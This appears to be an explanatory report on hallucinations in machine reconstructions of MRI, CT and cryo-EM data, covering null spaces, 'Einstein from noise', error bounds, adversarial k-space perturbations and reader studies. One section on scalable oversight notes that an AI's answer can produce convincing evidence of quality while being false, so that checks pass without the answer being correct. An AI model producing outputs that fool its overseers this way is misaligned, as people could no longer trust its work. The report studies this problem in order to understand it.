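# Overseeing machine reconstructions of evidence when no ground truth exists

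## How a reconstruction can fit the data and still be wrong

Reconstruction is the computation of an object, a scene or a text from a record that captures only part of it. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner collects radio signals from a patient's head, and software turns them into a picture of the brain. Other programs produce a sharp face from a blurred photograph, or the missing words of a damaged inscription. Mathematicians call these inverse problems because the computation runs from an effect back to its cause. Most have no unique answer because recording discards information. A mask hides pixels, for example, and blur removes fine detail. One observation may then fit many different originals, as Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*.

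A reconstruction method has to fill in what the data leave out. Older methods used hand-written rules, such as favoring smooth images, while neural networks learn from training images what objects usually look like. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes this shift in medical scanning. With either approach, the output can look finished. The overseer, who must decide whether to accept it, may be a radiologist, a judge or an editor of ancient texts, and often cannot see the original.

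### A scanner with two pixels

Suppose a scanner images objects made of two pixels and records only the sum of their brightnesses. The rule by which an object produces a measurement is called the forward model, which here is "add the two pixels". In general notation, y = A(x) + n, where x is the object, A the forward model, n the noise and y the measurement. The object in the scanner is (5, 5), and the scanner reads 10. Its software has learned from thousands of objects like (8, 2), so it returns (8, 2), which is wrong but also sums to 10.

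The ground truth is the actual object, known independently of the reconstruction. People at the scanner don't have it, but they can test data consistency by passing the reconstruction through the forward model and comparing the result with the reading. The reconstructed values, 8 and 2, add up to 10, and the scanner also read 10, so the difference between them, the residual, is zero. The error, reconstruction minus object, is (3, -3), which doesn't affect the sum because 3 and -3 cancel.

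Every change of the form (t, -t) cancels in the same way. Together these changes make up the scanner's null space, the set of changes to an object that do not alter the measurement. Bhadra and colleagues call null-space components "invisible" to the imaging system.

No check that uses only this measurement can show whether the proposed answer (8, 2) is correct. Its only inputs are the number 10 and the proposed answer, and both would be the same if the object really were (8, 2). So a check that rejects the answer when it is false would also reject it when it is true.

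Bhadra and colleagues split a reconstruction into the part that the measurement fixes and the part in the null space, which the measurement cannot detect. For the two-pixel case, (8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, -3). The first term divides the total evenly, which requires no knowledge of typical objects. Errors in that part can be computed from the data, but mapping errors in the null-space part requires the true object. Always dividing evenly isn't safe either, because it is right for an object that was (5, 5) but would erase a real difference in one that was (8, 2).

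The difference of 6 between the reconstructed pixels comes entirely from the prior, which is what the system assumes or has learned about typical objects. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, note that this knowledge is not specific to the person in the scanner, and that no later processing can recover a detail the device did not measure. A prior is still useful, because if 95 of every 100 objects that sum to 10 are (8, 2), the software is right 95 times. It is wrong on the other five, and unusual cases are often the ones a doctor is looking for. Granstedt and colleagues add that even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities.

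Real measurements contain noise, so a reconstruction counts as consistent with the data if it agrees within a tolerance. This enlarges the blind region. If the scanner had a second detector that recorded one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, that detector would read 0.06 for (8, 2) and 0 for (5, 5) without noise. With noise of around 0.1, the two objects would remain indistinguishable.

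Building data consistency into the software does not remove the problem. Jin and colleagues study solvers based on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. These solvers alternate between an update from the prior and a correction towards the measurement. Suppose the measured sum is 10 and the prior proposes (9, 3). The simplest correction subtracts 1 from each pixel, giving (8, 2). The sum now matches the measurement, but the pixels still differ by 6, as the prior proposed, and further corrections of this kind will never change that difference.

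### Hallucination, blur and noise

A hallucination is plausible content in a reconstruction that is false of the object measured. It may add a structure or remove one. Noise and blur are different, more ordinary faults. Returning (5.2, 4.9) when the object is (5, 5) would be noise, and returning (5, 5) when the object is (8, 2) would be blur. In a full-sized image, a viewer can usually see that an area is blurred and distrust it. But if the software replaces a lesion with crisp, healthy-looking tissue, the image shows no sign of the error.

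Jin and colleagues count content as a hallucination if the procedure introduced or greatly amplified it, it looks like meaningful structure, and it is unfaithful to the original. The source of the error matters to these definitions. In a simulated MRI study, Bhadra and colleagues found the same false structure in the output of three quite different reconstruction methods. They traced it to noise they had added to the measurements and did not count it as a hallucination, because no prior had produced it. Engineers need this distinction to know what to repair, though it matters little to a patient.

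Jin and colleagues also classify errors by how they look. Type I errors are visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the output alone. Type II errors are details that seem reasonable in isolation but disagree with the original. With two pixels, (40, -30) would be Type I because brightness can't be negative, even though the values sum to 10, while (8, 2) would be Type II. Granstedt and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for plausible errors, which excludes most Type I errors. This narrower sense is the one that matters for an overseer.

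Their example is a computed tomography (CT) scan, an X-ray image of a slice through the body. Scanning from too few angles leaves streaks that anyone can see and a specialist can trace to their cause. An AI model that sharpened a quarter-resolution version of a scan instead added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots. These became evident only when the result was compared with an image computed by a conventional formula from the complete data. Such a fuller or independent measurement, called a reference, stands in for ground truth in a test, though it has its own noise and blind spots.

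Whether a reconstruction looks plausible is separate from whether it fits the data. An answer of (8, 4) looks as natural as (8, 2), but it sums to 12 instead of the measured 10, so a residual check catches it. *HalluGen* (2025), a method for deliberately adding errors to images, distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the measurement, from extrinsic ones, which are consistent with it but still false. Neither visual inspection nor a residual check catches an error that is both plausible and extrinsic.

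Jin and colleagues had three readers compare two reconstructions of each of 1,000 blurred face photographs, with and without the original alongside. One reconstruction came from a standard diffusion solver and the other from a version modified to invent less. Without the originals, the majority favoured the modified version on 7 images and the standard one on 6, with 987 ties. With the originals, the majority favoured the modified version on 25 and the standard one on 4, with 971 ties. Seeing the originals helped readers notice differences they had mostly missed, but the effect is small. A tie means only that readers saw no reason to prefer one image, so both could still be unfaithful.

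### Einstein from noise

A prior can produce a result to which the object contributed nothing. The standard demonstration comes from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which photographs frozen molecules with an electron beam. The beam damages the molecules, so microscopists keep the dose low, and a single image then holds too little signal to show molecular detail. TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis*, an online textbook chapter, explains that microscopists therefore combine images of many copies of the same molecule. Averaging the images strengthens the signal from the molecule and cancels the noise, which differs from image to image. Because the copies lie at unknown positions and angles, software has to align the images first, often by matching each to a template, a picture of what the molecule should look like.

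Aligning images of pure noise to a template and averaging them can reproduce the template. *Einstein from Noise*, by Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), explains how this happens with a portrait of Albert Einstein. The software shifts each noise image to where it best matches the portrait, then averages the shifted images. The result is a blurred Einstein, whereas without the shifts the noise would cancel out. The well-known picture made this way used 1,000 noise images, and *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, credits it to a 2009 paper by M. Shatsky and colleagues. The structural biologist Richard Henderson named the effect "Einstein from noise" in a 2013 warning to the field, according to *Quantification of model bias underlying the phenomenon of "Einstein from noise"*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues.

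A two-pixel example shows the mechanism. The template is bright on the left, (1, 0), and each noise image is two random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Aligning an image to the template means swapping its pixels whenever the right one is brighter. The left pixel then always holds the larger number, and the average over many images tends to (0.56, -0.56), bright on the left. Without the swap, the average tends to (0, 0). The pattern comes from the choice of when to swap, which depends on both the noise and the template.

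For full images, Balanov and colleagues prove which features of the template appear in the average. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase, and the phases largely determine edges and contours. As the number M of noise images grows, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The strengths need not converge, so the average resembles the template portrait but may not match it exactly.

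More data therefore makes the false result steadier. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) shows this for a simplified model with rotations, in which extra observations reduce the random scatter around a biased average but do not reduce the bias. A weak real signal does not remove the bias either, because when the template is rich enough, a signal of small strength η moves the average away from its pure-noise value only by an amount of order η². The model omits much of what a cryo-EM laboratory does, so it explains the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how often real structures are affected.

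Selecting images can introduce the same error as shifting them. Wang and colleagues generated two million noise images of 120 by 120 pixels and ranked them by their correlation with a portrait of Einstein, where 1 is a perfect match. The best single image reached only 0.039, but the average of the best 800 reached 0.650. For the average of the best m out of n images, each with p pixels, they derive a correlation of roughly √(2γ/(1+2γ)), with γ = (m/p) ln(n/m). The formula doesn't depend on the portrait, and the same method reproduced a chessboard and a leopard cat from noise just as well.

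In 2013 the effect became part of a dispute over a team's published structure of an HIV surface protein. Critics argued that the team's images might contain only noise. The team defended the structure's validity in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013).

### Checks that remain without ground truth

An overseer who cannot see the original can still use five kinds of check: data consistency, known-answer tests, a second measurement, independent readers, and limits on what the system may assume.

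Checking data consistency takes little compute and is worth doing because it eliminates answers like (8, 4), but it is easy to overrate. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. They describe the residual check as common and conclude that it cannot detect anything a system adds in the null space.

In a known-answer test, the testers know the right answer and the system does not receive it. If the system answers (8, 2) for an object known to be (5, 5), the test reveals the error. If the test uses a hundred objects like (8, 2), the same system passes every time, so the value of a pass depends on the choice of cases. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, based such a test on Einstein from noise, with "nothing there" as the known answer. He aligned real particle images and an equal number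 of noise images to the same published structure. For a limpet blood protein and a virus that infects bacteria, the real images gave much sharper reconstructions than noise did. For the disputed HIV protein, images and noise gave practically the same curve, and both appeared to support the claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). When he let the alignment use only detail coarser than 20 ångströms, the HIV images yielded nothing finer than 18 ångströms. Heymann concluded that the HIV images were indistinguishable from noise. This finding is about the images, and a structure could in principle be correct even if the images offered as evidence do not support it.

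A second measurement helps only if its null space differs from the first's. Measuring the sum of the two pixels again gives 10 and can't rule out (8, 2), but measuring the left pixel alone gives 5 and does. In cryo-EM, laboratories can use tilt pairs, which are two photographs of the same particles at different tilts, to check the software's estimated orientations, which should differ consistently between the two. Laboratories also split their images into halves and process each half separately from a very coarse starting map. The map must be coarse because two halves aligned to the same detailed template could agree merely because they share it.

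Independent readers can be misled in the same way. Two radiologists who see only (8, 2) see the same false detail, and two programs trained on the same objects will both return it. A system's own uncertainty estimate doesn't solve the problem, because Mai and colleagues note that it can be highly confident about a hallucinated region. Readers help when they have the raw record, another record, or experience that the prior lacks. Heymann notes that re-analysis is also laborious and requires an outsider who is capable, unbiased and motivated.

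The last check works on the prior itself. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of allowed objects that fit a measurement the feasible set, and proves that its size limits how large certain hallucinations can be. This limit doesn't require ground truth. If the only assumption is that brightness cannot be negative, the two-pixel feasible set runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and a pixel can be wrong by as much as 10. If there are good grounds to believe that neighbouring pixels differ by at most 2, the set shrinks to the range between (6, 4) and (4, 6), and (8, 2) is excluded. The resulting bound is only as trustworthy as the grounds for believing that neighbouring pixels are this similar.

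Another way to limit a prior is to withhold part of it. In *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching for high-resolution structure determination*, researchers deleted 3% of a molecular template and checked whether the missing piece reappeared in the reconstruction. They measured the bias as Ω = (ρ_full - ρ_omit)/ρ_full, where ρ_full and ρ_omit are the densities reconstructed in the deleted region using the full and the cut template. A score of 0 means that the density there came entirely from the images, and 1 means that it came entirely from the template.

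### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Scalable Oversight*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish, stresses that this supervision has to stay reliable even as the systems become smarter than humans. Proposals include having groups of weaker AIs supervise a stronger one and having AIs debate each other. The analogy with reconstruction is this report's own. An overseer who cannot verify an answer directly has only partial evidence of its quality, such as clear prose, cited sources that exist, or a program that passes its tests. A correct answer and a false one can produce the same evidence, just as (5, 5) and (8, 2) both add up to 10, and training a system to produce good evidence does not favor the correct answer. Researchers have put human and machine overseers in this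 position in experiments. Overseers are worse off than the analogy suggests, because engineers can work out from a scanner's physics exactly which errors they cannot see, and no comparable forward model exists for an AI system's answers.

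## Accelerated MRI: details the scanner did not measure

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the waves of different widths and directions that add up to an image, rather than recording the body point by point. Wide waves carry overall brightness and coarse shape, while narrow ones carry edges and fine texture. Engineers call the grid of these recordings k-space. When the grid is full, a standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform turns it into a picture.

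The scanner usually fills k-space line by line, which is why scans are slow. In the simplest kind of scan, every line takes the same time, so 320 lines at half a second each take 160 seconds, and recording only every fourth line takes 40 seconds. A shorter scan is easier on the patient and lets the hospital fit in more scans, but it collects less signal. Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners, puts the signal-to-noise ratio below 71% of the original at half the scan time, below 58% at a third and below 50% at a quarter. Those upper limits are the square roots of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, as one would expect if only the recording time mattered.

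A row of four pixels with brightnesses a, b, c and d shows what else goes missing. A full scan records four frequencies, enough to solve for all four brightnesses. If the scanner skips every second frequency, it keeps only a + b + c + d and a - b + c - d. Adding and subtracting these gives a + c and b + d, so, as with the two-pixel scanner, the sum of each pair is known but the difference is not. If the object is (8, 0, 0, 0), with one bright pixel, software that puts zeros in place of the skipped frequencies and applies the inverse transform produces (4, 0, 4, 0), two spots at half the brightness. In a full-sized scan, the same effect lays a ghostly second copy of the head over the first.

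Scanners can partly undo this with several receiver coils, each more sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. One coil might record a + 0.5c and another 0.5a + c, and those two equations determine both pixels. This is parallel imaging, the conventional way to speed up a scan. It works well only if the coils' sensitivities differ enough. If they record a + 0.9c and 0.9a + c, the two readings differ by only a tenth of the difference between the pixels. The software has to multiply that difference by ten, along with any noise in it.

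A neural network instead fills the gap using patterns learned from earlier scans. Developers start from complete scans, delete most of the k-space lines and train the network to recover the complete image from the rest. After training on enough head scans, it turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into (8, 0, 0, 0), because the complete scans don't contain ghosts, the false copies created by missing lines. It would do the same for a rare patient whose anatomy really was (4, 0, 4, 0), since that object produces the same two sums. Haller (2025) writes in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that AI tools for faster scanning have rapidly entered clinical use.

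### Mapping the error

Bhadra and colleagues used the split between measured and unmeasured content to make two maps showing where in an image a prior has gone wrong. One of them, the measurement-space map, is the difference between two images. The first is the image that the recorded lines support without any prior, which for their simulated scanner is the zero-filled one. The second is the part of the network's output that the recorded lines could detect. Computing this map requires no knowledge of the patient.

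The null-space map is the null-space part of the reconstruction minus that of the true object. If the true object is (4, 0, 4, 0) and the network returns (8, 0, 0, 0), the measurement-space map is zero everywhere and the null-space map is (4, 0, -4, 0). A hospital doesn't know the true object, so the null-space map is a laboratory tool for comparing methods on known images.

Bhadra and colleagues used it that way in a simulation that kept one k-space line in three. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, on 2,500 slices of adult brains and tested it on 69 other adult slices and 69 slices from children who had undergone brain surgery for epilepsy. They compared it with two methods that use no training images. Total variation favors images made of smooth patches with few edges, and a "deep image prior" fits an untrained network to one scan at a time.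 To separate false structures from speckle, they smoothed each null-space map, kept the brightest 5% and discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels.

Inside the flagged regions, Bhadra and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the truth by structural similarity, a score on which 1 is a perfect match. On adults, the trained network had a median of 0.84, against 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for the deep image prior. On children, it fell to 0.75, while the other two scored 0.73 and 0.76. The trained network's clear advantage on patients like those in its training set therefore disappeared on the others, and in one child's scan it added distinct false structures that the other methods did not. Age, surgery and the scanner all changed between the test sets, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. They also say their simulated single-coil scanner was not meant to model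 a real one accurately.

### The least error any method can make

Better training can improve scores like these, but there is a floor under the worst case. Let x be a brain without a lesion and x + d the same brain with a lesion d, and suppose both give the same measurement. A method that returns one image per measurement has to return the same image z for both patients. The distance between the two brains can't exceed the distance from one to z plus the distance from z to the other:

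‖d‖ ≤ ‖(x + d) - z‖ + ‖z - x‖

The terms on the right are the method's errors on the two patients. Their sum is at least the size of d, so at least one of them is at least half the size of d. The argument doesn't depend on how the method produces z, so it applies equally to a neural network, an older algorithm and a person working by hand.

Suppose the lesion has a brightness of 10. A method that draws it at 5 is wrong by 5 for both the patient who has the lesion and the patient who doesn't. No method can have a smaller worst-case error, but the result is an undesirable grey smudge. Developers usually don't train for the worst case. If a network learns to minimize its average squared error, its best output is the lesion's brightness multiplied by its probability. When one in every 100 patients with this measurement has the lesion, that output is 0.1, which is invisible, so 99 patients get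 an almost perfect image and the one with the lesion gets an image that doesn't show it.

If the noise can be as large as ε, two brains can produce the same reading even when their noise-free measurements differ, as long as the difference is less than 2ε.

In *The troublesome kernel* ("kernel" is another word for null space), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) studied how such pairs affect trained networks. One effect is detail transfer. Suppose a network reconstructs the brain with the lesion to within an error of 1. The healthy brain gives the same measurement and therefore the same output, so the network is wrong by at least 9 on the healthy brain, showing a lesion that patient does not have. High accuracy on one image causes the false detail in the other. SIAM Review published a later version in 2025. According to Iagaru and colleagues, two of whom also worked on it, its theorems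 show that reconstructing particular images too accurately causes hallucinations with high probability when the problem is ill-posed.

The trade-off between accuracy and stability appears when the measurements of the two brains differ by a small amount δ instead of zero. A method can now reconstruct both to within an error η, but its output must change by at least ‖d‖ - 2η when its input changes by δ. With a lesion of size 10, an error of 1 and a δ of 0.01, the method must amplify the difference in measurements at least 800 times. Noise of about 0.01 could then add the lesion to the image or remove it. A method that barely responds to such small differences is stable, but it will produce nearly the same image for both patients. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that networks can outperform the established sparse methods, which assume that an image has a simple description in terms of waves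 or edges, only by becoming less stable, and that they lose more stability the more they improve on those methods.

They also prove that each harmful disturbance is surrounded by others that do similar damage, so random noise has a nonzero chance of producing one. That chance could be one in a billion, so the proof is of little use to a hospital. Their experiment is more suggestive. They added 100 random noise patterns to an image, picked out by eye the one that most disturbed a network's reconstruction, and found a false dark area in the result. They repeated this with 20 new patterns and then with a single one. The experiment gives no error rate, because it used one network and one image and they chose the worst cases.

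### Bounds that need no true image

Iagaru and colleagues develop the argument so that someone could apply it to a particular scan. If a method's outputs are realistic and consistent with the data, the details it hallucinates can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible set, which is the distance between the set's two most different members. If such a method also returns nearly the same image every time, it will hallucinate details of up to half the diameter for some patient. So will a method whose output hardly reacts to noise. A method can avoid this by returning a wide range of images for one scan, which at least shows the radiologist that the data are not enough to determine the image. The other remedies are to measure more or to justify a narrower prior.

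They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for false details. A data-consistent method puts a false detail d on a patient x exactly when it reconstructs x + d from the same readings with an error of no more than half the size of d. This allows a test that doesn't require the patient's true anatomy. The overseer takes a reconstruction with a suspicious spot, simulates a scan of it, adds noise and reconstructs it again. If the spot comes back every time, and a realistic image without the spot also fits the data, the method would have shown the spot to a patient who didn't have it. The overseer then knows that the spot could be false, but not whether this patient has it.

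The theory assumes that noise adds to the signal and stays below a known limit, and that someone can specify which images are realistic. In practice, a finite collection of scans represents the realistic images. It will lack some of the image pairs needed to compute the diameter correctly, so the computed diameter will be too small. The resulting lower bound on error is still valid, because the true bound can only be higher, but the theory's guarantee against larger hallucinations no longer holds.

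The researchers tested the approach on fastMRI, a public collection of raw scanner data, using more than 16,500 brain slices and a simulated single-coil scan at eightfold acceleration. They first looked for two slices with indistinguishable measurements and found none. This result offers little reassurance, because two real brains differ in many places, while the clinically important case is a pair that differs in only one.

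So they built such pairs by hand. They cut a detail out of one scan, kept only the part of it that lies in the null space, and blended that part into another scan. If the result still looks like a brain with the detail, the scanner can't tell whether the detail is there. This worked for blood vessels, both added and removed, and for a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the middle of the brain. In each case, a U-Net produced almost the same image from the edited scan as from the original, so the change did not appear. If the edited scan had come from a real patient, the reconstruction would have missed the cyst.

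A mass from another patient gave a different result. Once the researchers had removed the part that the scanner could detect, what was left no longer resembled the original mass. No data-consistent method could have produced that mass from the first patient's data. Some findings in an accelerated image are therefore much safer to rely on than others, and the physics of the scan can help identify them.

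In one test, researchers treated a scan with a pasted anomaly as the truth and reconstructed it repeatedly with different noise. The outputs differed from the image without the anomaly by no more than about 1% of the anomaly's size. Rerunning the reconstruction would therefore have given a doctor the same wrong answer every time. To see how tight the lower bound on error is, the researchers swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, between scans and analysed 1,686 of the resulting pairs. The network rarely did as well as the bound allows, but its worst errors were of the same order of magnitude as the bound.

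These results may not hold in hospitals, for two reasons. The researchers judged by eye whether the edited scans were realistic, and a radiologist might reject some of them. Also, a real scanner with many coils gets more information from each line than their simulated one, so its null space at the same acceleration is probably smaller.

### Small disturbances, old and new

Much of this theory grew out of an experiment that Vegard Antun and colleagues published in 2020. They searched for changes to an image that a person would not notice but that would disrupt a network's reconstruction. Gottschling and colleagues reproduce several of the results. A network called AUTOMAP recovered the original image well but produced severe artefacts as the added disturbance grew, although the disturbance remained hard to see. Another network, Deep MRI, produced a false feature that a reader could not easily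 dismiss as unphysical. A sparse method still performed adequately on the same altered data.

The comparison favored the sparse method because the researchers had designed the disturbance to upset the network. Mohammad Darestani and colleagues later tailored disturbances to each method separately and found classical algorithms vulnerable too, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026). The paper also cites a study by Martin Genzel and colleagues that instead found networks resilient. In the view of Buğday and colleagues, most of the literature still regards classical methods as the stable ones, but there is no consensus.

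Conventional multi-coil reconstruction can multiply a small difference by ten, whether the difference came from the patient, from noise or from an attacker. But the damage tends to be visible. Siemens Healthineers shows spine images in which the conventional method produces "noise clouds" that grow with acceleration. The noise is unpleasant to look at, but it lets the radiologist see where the data are weak. In images from the company's AI product, these regions are not obvious because the software has removed the noise, and detail there may be blurred instead.

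Buğday and colleagues tried to insert a chosen detail into reconstructions, rather than just make them worse. They drew a short white line in the middle of a reconstructed image, then searched for a tiny change to the k-space data that would make a network produce the line without altering the rest of the image. They attacked two networks pretrained on fastMRI, a U-Net and VarNet, using knee and brain scans. Before reconstruction, the clean and altered scans were practically identical, with a structural similarity that rounded to 1.00. After reconstruction of the multi-coil brain scans, the average similarity was 0.68 for the U-Net and 0.98 for VarNet. The attack also often distorted tissue well outside the target area, in ways the researchers considered biologically plausible.

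They then asked whether a hospital could detect the manipulation by comparing the network's image with one from total variation. Three standard quality scores gave almost the same distributions for clean and manipulated scans. This is probably because the two methods' images differ a little everywhere, so adding a short line barely changes the scores.

Buğday and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that such disturbances may also arise spontaneously from noise. Their 150-step search could use the network itself to find the most damaging direction among many thousands, and random noise has almost no chance of closely matching that direction. Their result matters for deliberate tampering, and it confirms that the networks can produce convincing false detail from nearly unchanged data. Tests on ordinary scans are needed to measure how often this happens with ordinary patients.

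### False structures in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge was a test of that sort. Teams reconstructed images from scans with most of the k-space lines removed, and the organizers kept the complete scans as the reference. Nobody had tampered with the data, and the teams were trying to be accurate.

Iagaru and colleagues note that false structures still appeared, even among the highest-ranked entries. Buğday and colleagues reprint an example in which the reconstruction contains an extra sulcus, one of the grooves in the surface of the brain, that is absent from the original. Brains normally have grooves, so the extra one doesn't look suspicious until someone compares the reconstruction with the complete scan. Buğday and colleagues also show the reverse error, from a separate study of knees, where a reconstruction removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a cartilage pad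 in the joint.

A good average score does little to rule out false structures. Suppose a reconstruction of 320 by 320 pixels (102,400 in total) is perfect except for a false structure of 100 pixels, each wrong by a full unit of brightness. Its root-mean-square error is √(100/102,400), or about 0.03. Another reconstruction that is wrong by a harmless 0.05 everywhere scores worse. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure error inside a chosen region of interest, which works if one knows which region to check.

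### A commercial system on real patients

Unlike the challenge entries, which are research software, Deep Resolve Boost is a product that Siemens Healthineers sells for its scanners. Behl presents it in *Deep Resolve*, a company publication, as AI-based reconstruction that addresses image noise. Arsany Hakim and colleagues evaluated it for two-dimensional scans in neuroradiology, in an American Journal of Neuroradiology study that Iagaru and colleagues quote at some length. Hakim's team compared accelerated scans reconstructed by the product with standard acquisitions.

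Their overall ratings were favorable. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it was as good as in the standard acquisition or better in 95.7% of sequences. (A sequence is one run of the scanner with particular settings, and an examination includes several.) But the accelerated images showed some important structures less clearly, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. Existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8%, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter.

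The 84.8% figure shows that new artefacts are common in these images, but not how many could mislead anyone. Iagaru and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing these figures as evidence that hallucinations are not rare in MRI. An artefact can be a streak or a ripple that any radiologist would recognize, and the 84.8% does not separate those from spots that could pass for disease. Some of the artefacts may not be inventions of the network. Siemens Healthineers warns that denoising can accentuate known artefacts because there is less noise to hide them.

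Hakim and colleagues show two patients whose accelerated FLAIR images looked slightly better overall than the standard ones, with less noise, but had new spots in the temporal lobes that might have passed for abnormal tissue. FLAIR scans darken fluid so that many lesions stand out as bright areas. To find out whether the spots were real, the researchers checked other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions there.

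The other sequences serve as a second measurement with different gaps. A lesion should still appear when the scanner records the same tissue with different settings, while an artefact of one reconstruction should not. This check needs no extra scans, because the other sequences already exist. However, some lesions show up on only one type of image, so their absence from another doesn't always rule them out. And if a hospital accelerates every sequence with the same product, the images may contain the same kinds of error. In these two patients, the high-resolution 3D images provided a strong check because they covered the same regions in finer detail.

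The risk therefore also depends on how people use the scan. A radiologist needs a full examination on the screen to do what Hakim and colleagues did, and someone who looks at a single accelerated sequence, perhaps because it was ordered for speed, doesn't have one.

### What reader studies can rule out

Other studies have found little difference between accelerated and standard scans. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a study by Altmann and colleagues of 211 participants, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. The two kinds of brain scan were interchangeable on most quality measures, and readers rated the accelerated scans, which were four times faster, higher for overall quality and diagnostic confidence. In such studies, "interchangeable" generally means that swapping one scan for the other doesn't make readers disagree more than they already do.

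This is good evidence that accelerated scans are good enough for ordinary stroke work. It doesn't contradict Hakim and colleagues, who counted artefacts, because a scan can have a new artefact in the brainstem and still show a stroke elsewhere. The sample is also too small to rule out rare invented details. Even if none of the 211 patients had a false lesion, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, or one patient in 70, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of patients).

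Higher confidence is harder to interpret, because it may come from better images or from software that makes an image more persuasive without adding information. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* isolates this second effect in breast MRI by processing identical raw data with and without Deep Resolve. Measured contrast hardly rose, and the researchers considered the increase of limited practical relevance. Perceived contrast improved substantially, which they attribute to sharper boundaries and less noise. This may well help a radiologist find a tumor, but it would presumably also make a false boundary easier to believe.

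Similar scores can also come from readers who don't agree on what they are scoring. When Lyo and colleagues compared conventional and deep learning MRI, the average ratings for noise, structure and overall quality were about 3.5, slightly above neutral. Agreement between readers was poor, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Lyo and colleagues interpreted the inconsistency as evidence that the two kinds of image were functionally equivalent, but it is at least as much evidence that the ratings were too unreliable to detect a difference.

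The choice of reference matters too. *Reconstruction of shoulder MRI using deep learning and compressed sensing*, a study of healthy volunteers, compared new fast scans with the hospital's existing ones, which were already accelerated 2.3-fold in 2D and eightfold in 3D. The new scans were not inferior, and two readers rated them between good and optimal. But the researchers warn that if every faster scan only has to match the previous one, quality can decline continuously without anyone noticing. For example, if each generation may be 5% worse than the last, five generations can pass every test and still reduce quality to 77% of the original. Testing on healthy volunteers also can't show whether a method erases lesions, because they have none.

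In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) compared two AI reconstructions of scans from 69 patients. They reported that the newer one improved detection of microbleeds, tiny deposits left by past bleeding in the brain. They took their reference standard from a separate 3D sequence of the same patients. With such a reference, a study can count the microbleeds that a reconstruction hides and the ones it adds, regardless of how good the images look to readers.

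## CT: testing a reconstruction method before patients depend on it

The CT example with the false bowel loops comes from an experiment at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reduced an image to a quarter of its resolution in each direction and had a neural network restore it. The restored image showed one continuous loop of bowel as two. Like the extra groove in the fastMRI challenge, the second loop could pass for normal anatomy, and only a comparison with the original image revealed the error.

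They could make that comparison because they had produced the poor image from a good one. A hospital that deliberately records less data has no better image of the same patient, so developers have to look for such errors beforehand, on scans for which a better image exists.

### Three ways to record less

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much of each beam reaches the other side. Each reading depends only on the total density along one line, like the sum recorded by the two-pixel scanner, so software needs many crossing lines to work out the density at each point. The classic formula, filtered back projection, uses no assumptions about what bodies look like. Radiation carries a long-term risk, so hospitals try to use the least that will still reveal disease.

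A low-dose scan uses fewer X-ray photons. Photons arrive at random, so a reading that averages 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that averages 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. This greater relative variation makes the image grainy. A learned method removes the grain by treating each faint variation as noise or tissue, based on earlier scans.

A sparse-view scan uses fewer angles, and a learned method replaces the resulting streaks with its estimate of what the missing angles would have shown. Super-resolution starts with an image whose pixels are too large and adds edges and texture finer than those pixels. The network that split the bowel loop had to produce 16 pixels for every one it received.

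Sparse-view and low-resolution scans have a null space, like MRI scans with skipped lines. A low-dose scan can record every line, but its noise may hide a faint lesion just as completely.

The bowel network was a generative adversarial network, which developers train using a second network that learns to distinguish restored images from real ones. Its training score combined the average squared difference from the true image with a bonus, weighted by one thousandth, for output that the second network classified as real. This bonus rewards realistic detail whether or not that detail is present in the patient.

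### What the usual tests miss

Whole-image scores can miss a small false structure in CT, as they can in MRI. In the bowel example, restoration made the image match the original better overall, even though it added the second loop.

Phantoms are test objects of known shape and material, such as a plastic cylinder with disks, wires or bars inside. Engineers use them to check whether a scanner shows each part at the right size and density, and to measure sharpness and noise. Kc and colleagues point out that these measurements were designed for linear methods, in which the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images. A linear method's response to simple objects therefore predicts its response to complicated ones. A neural network isn't linear, so it may reproduce a disk perfectly and still distort bowel, which the phantom doesn't contain.

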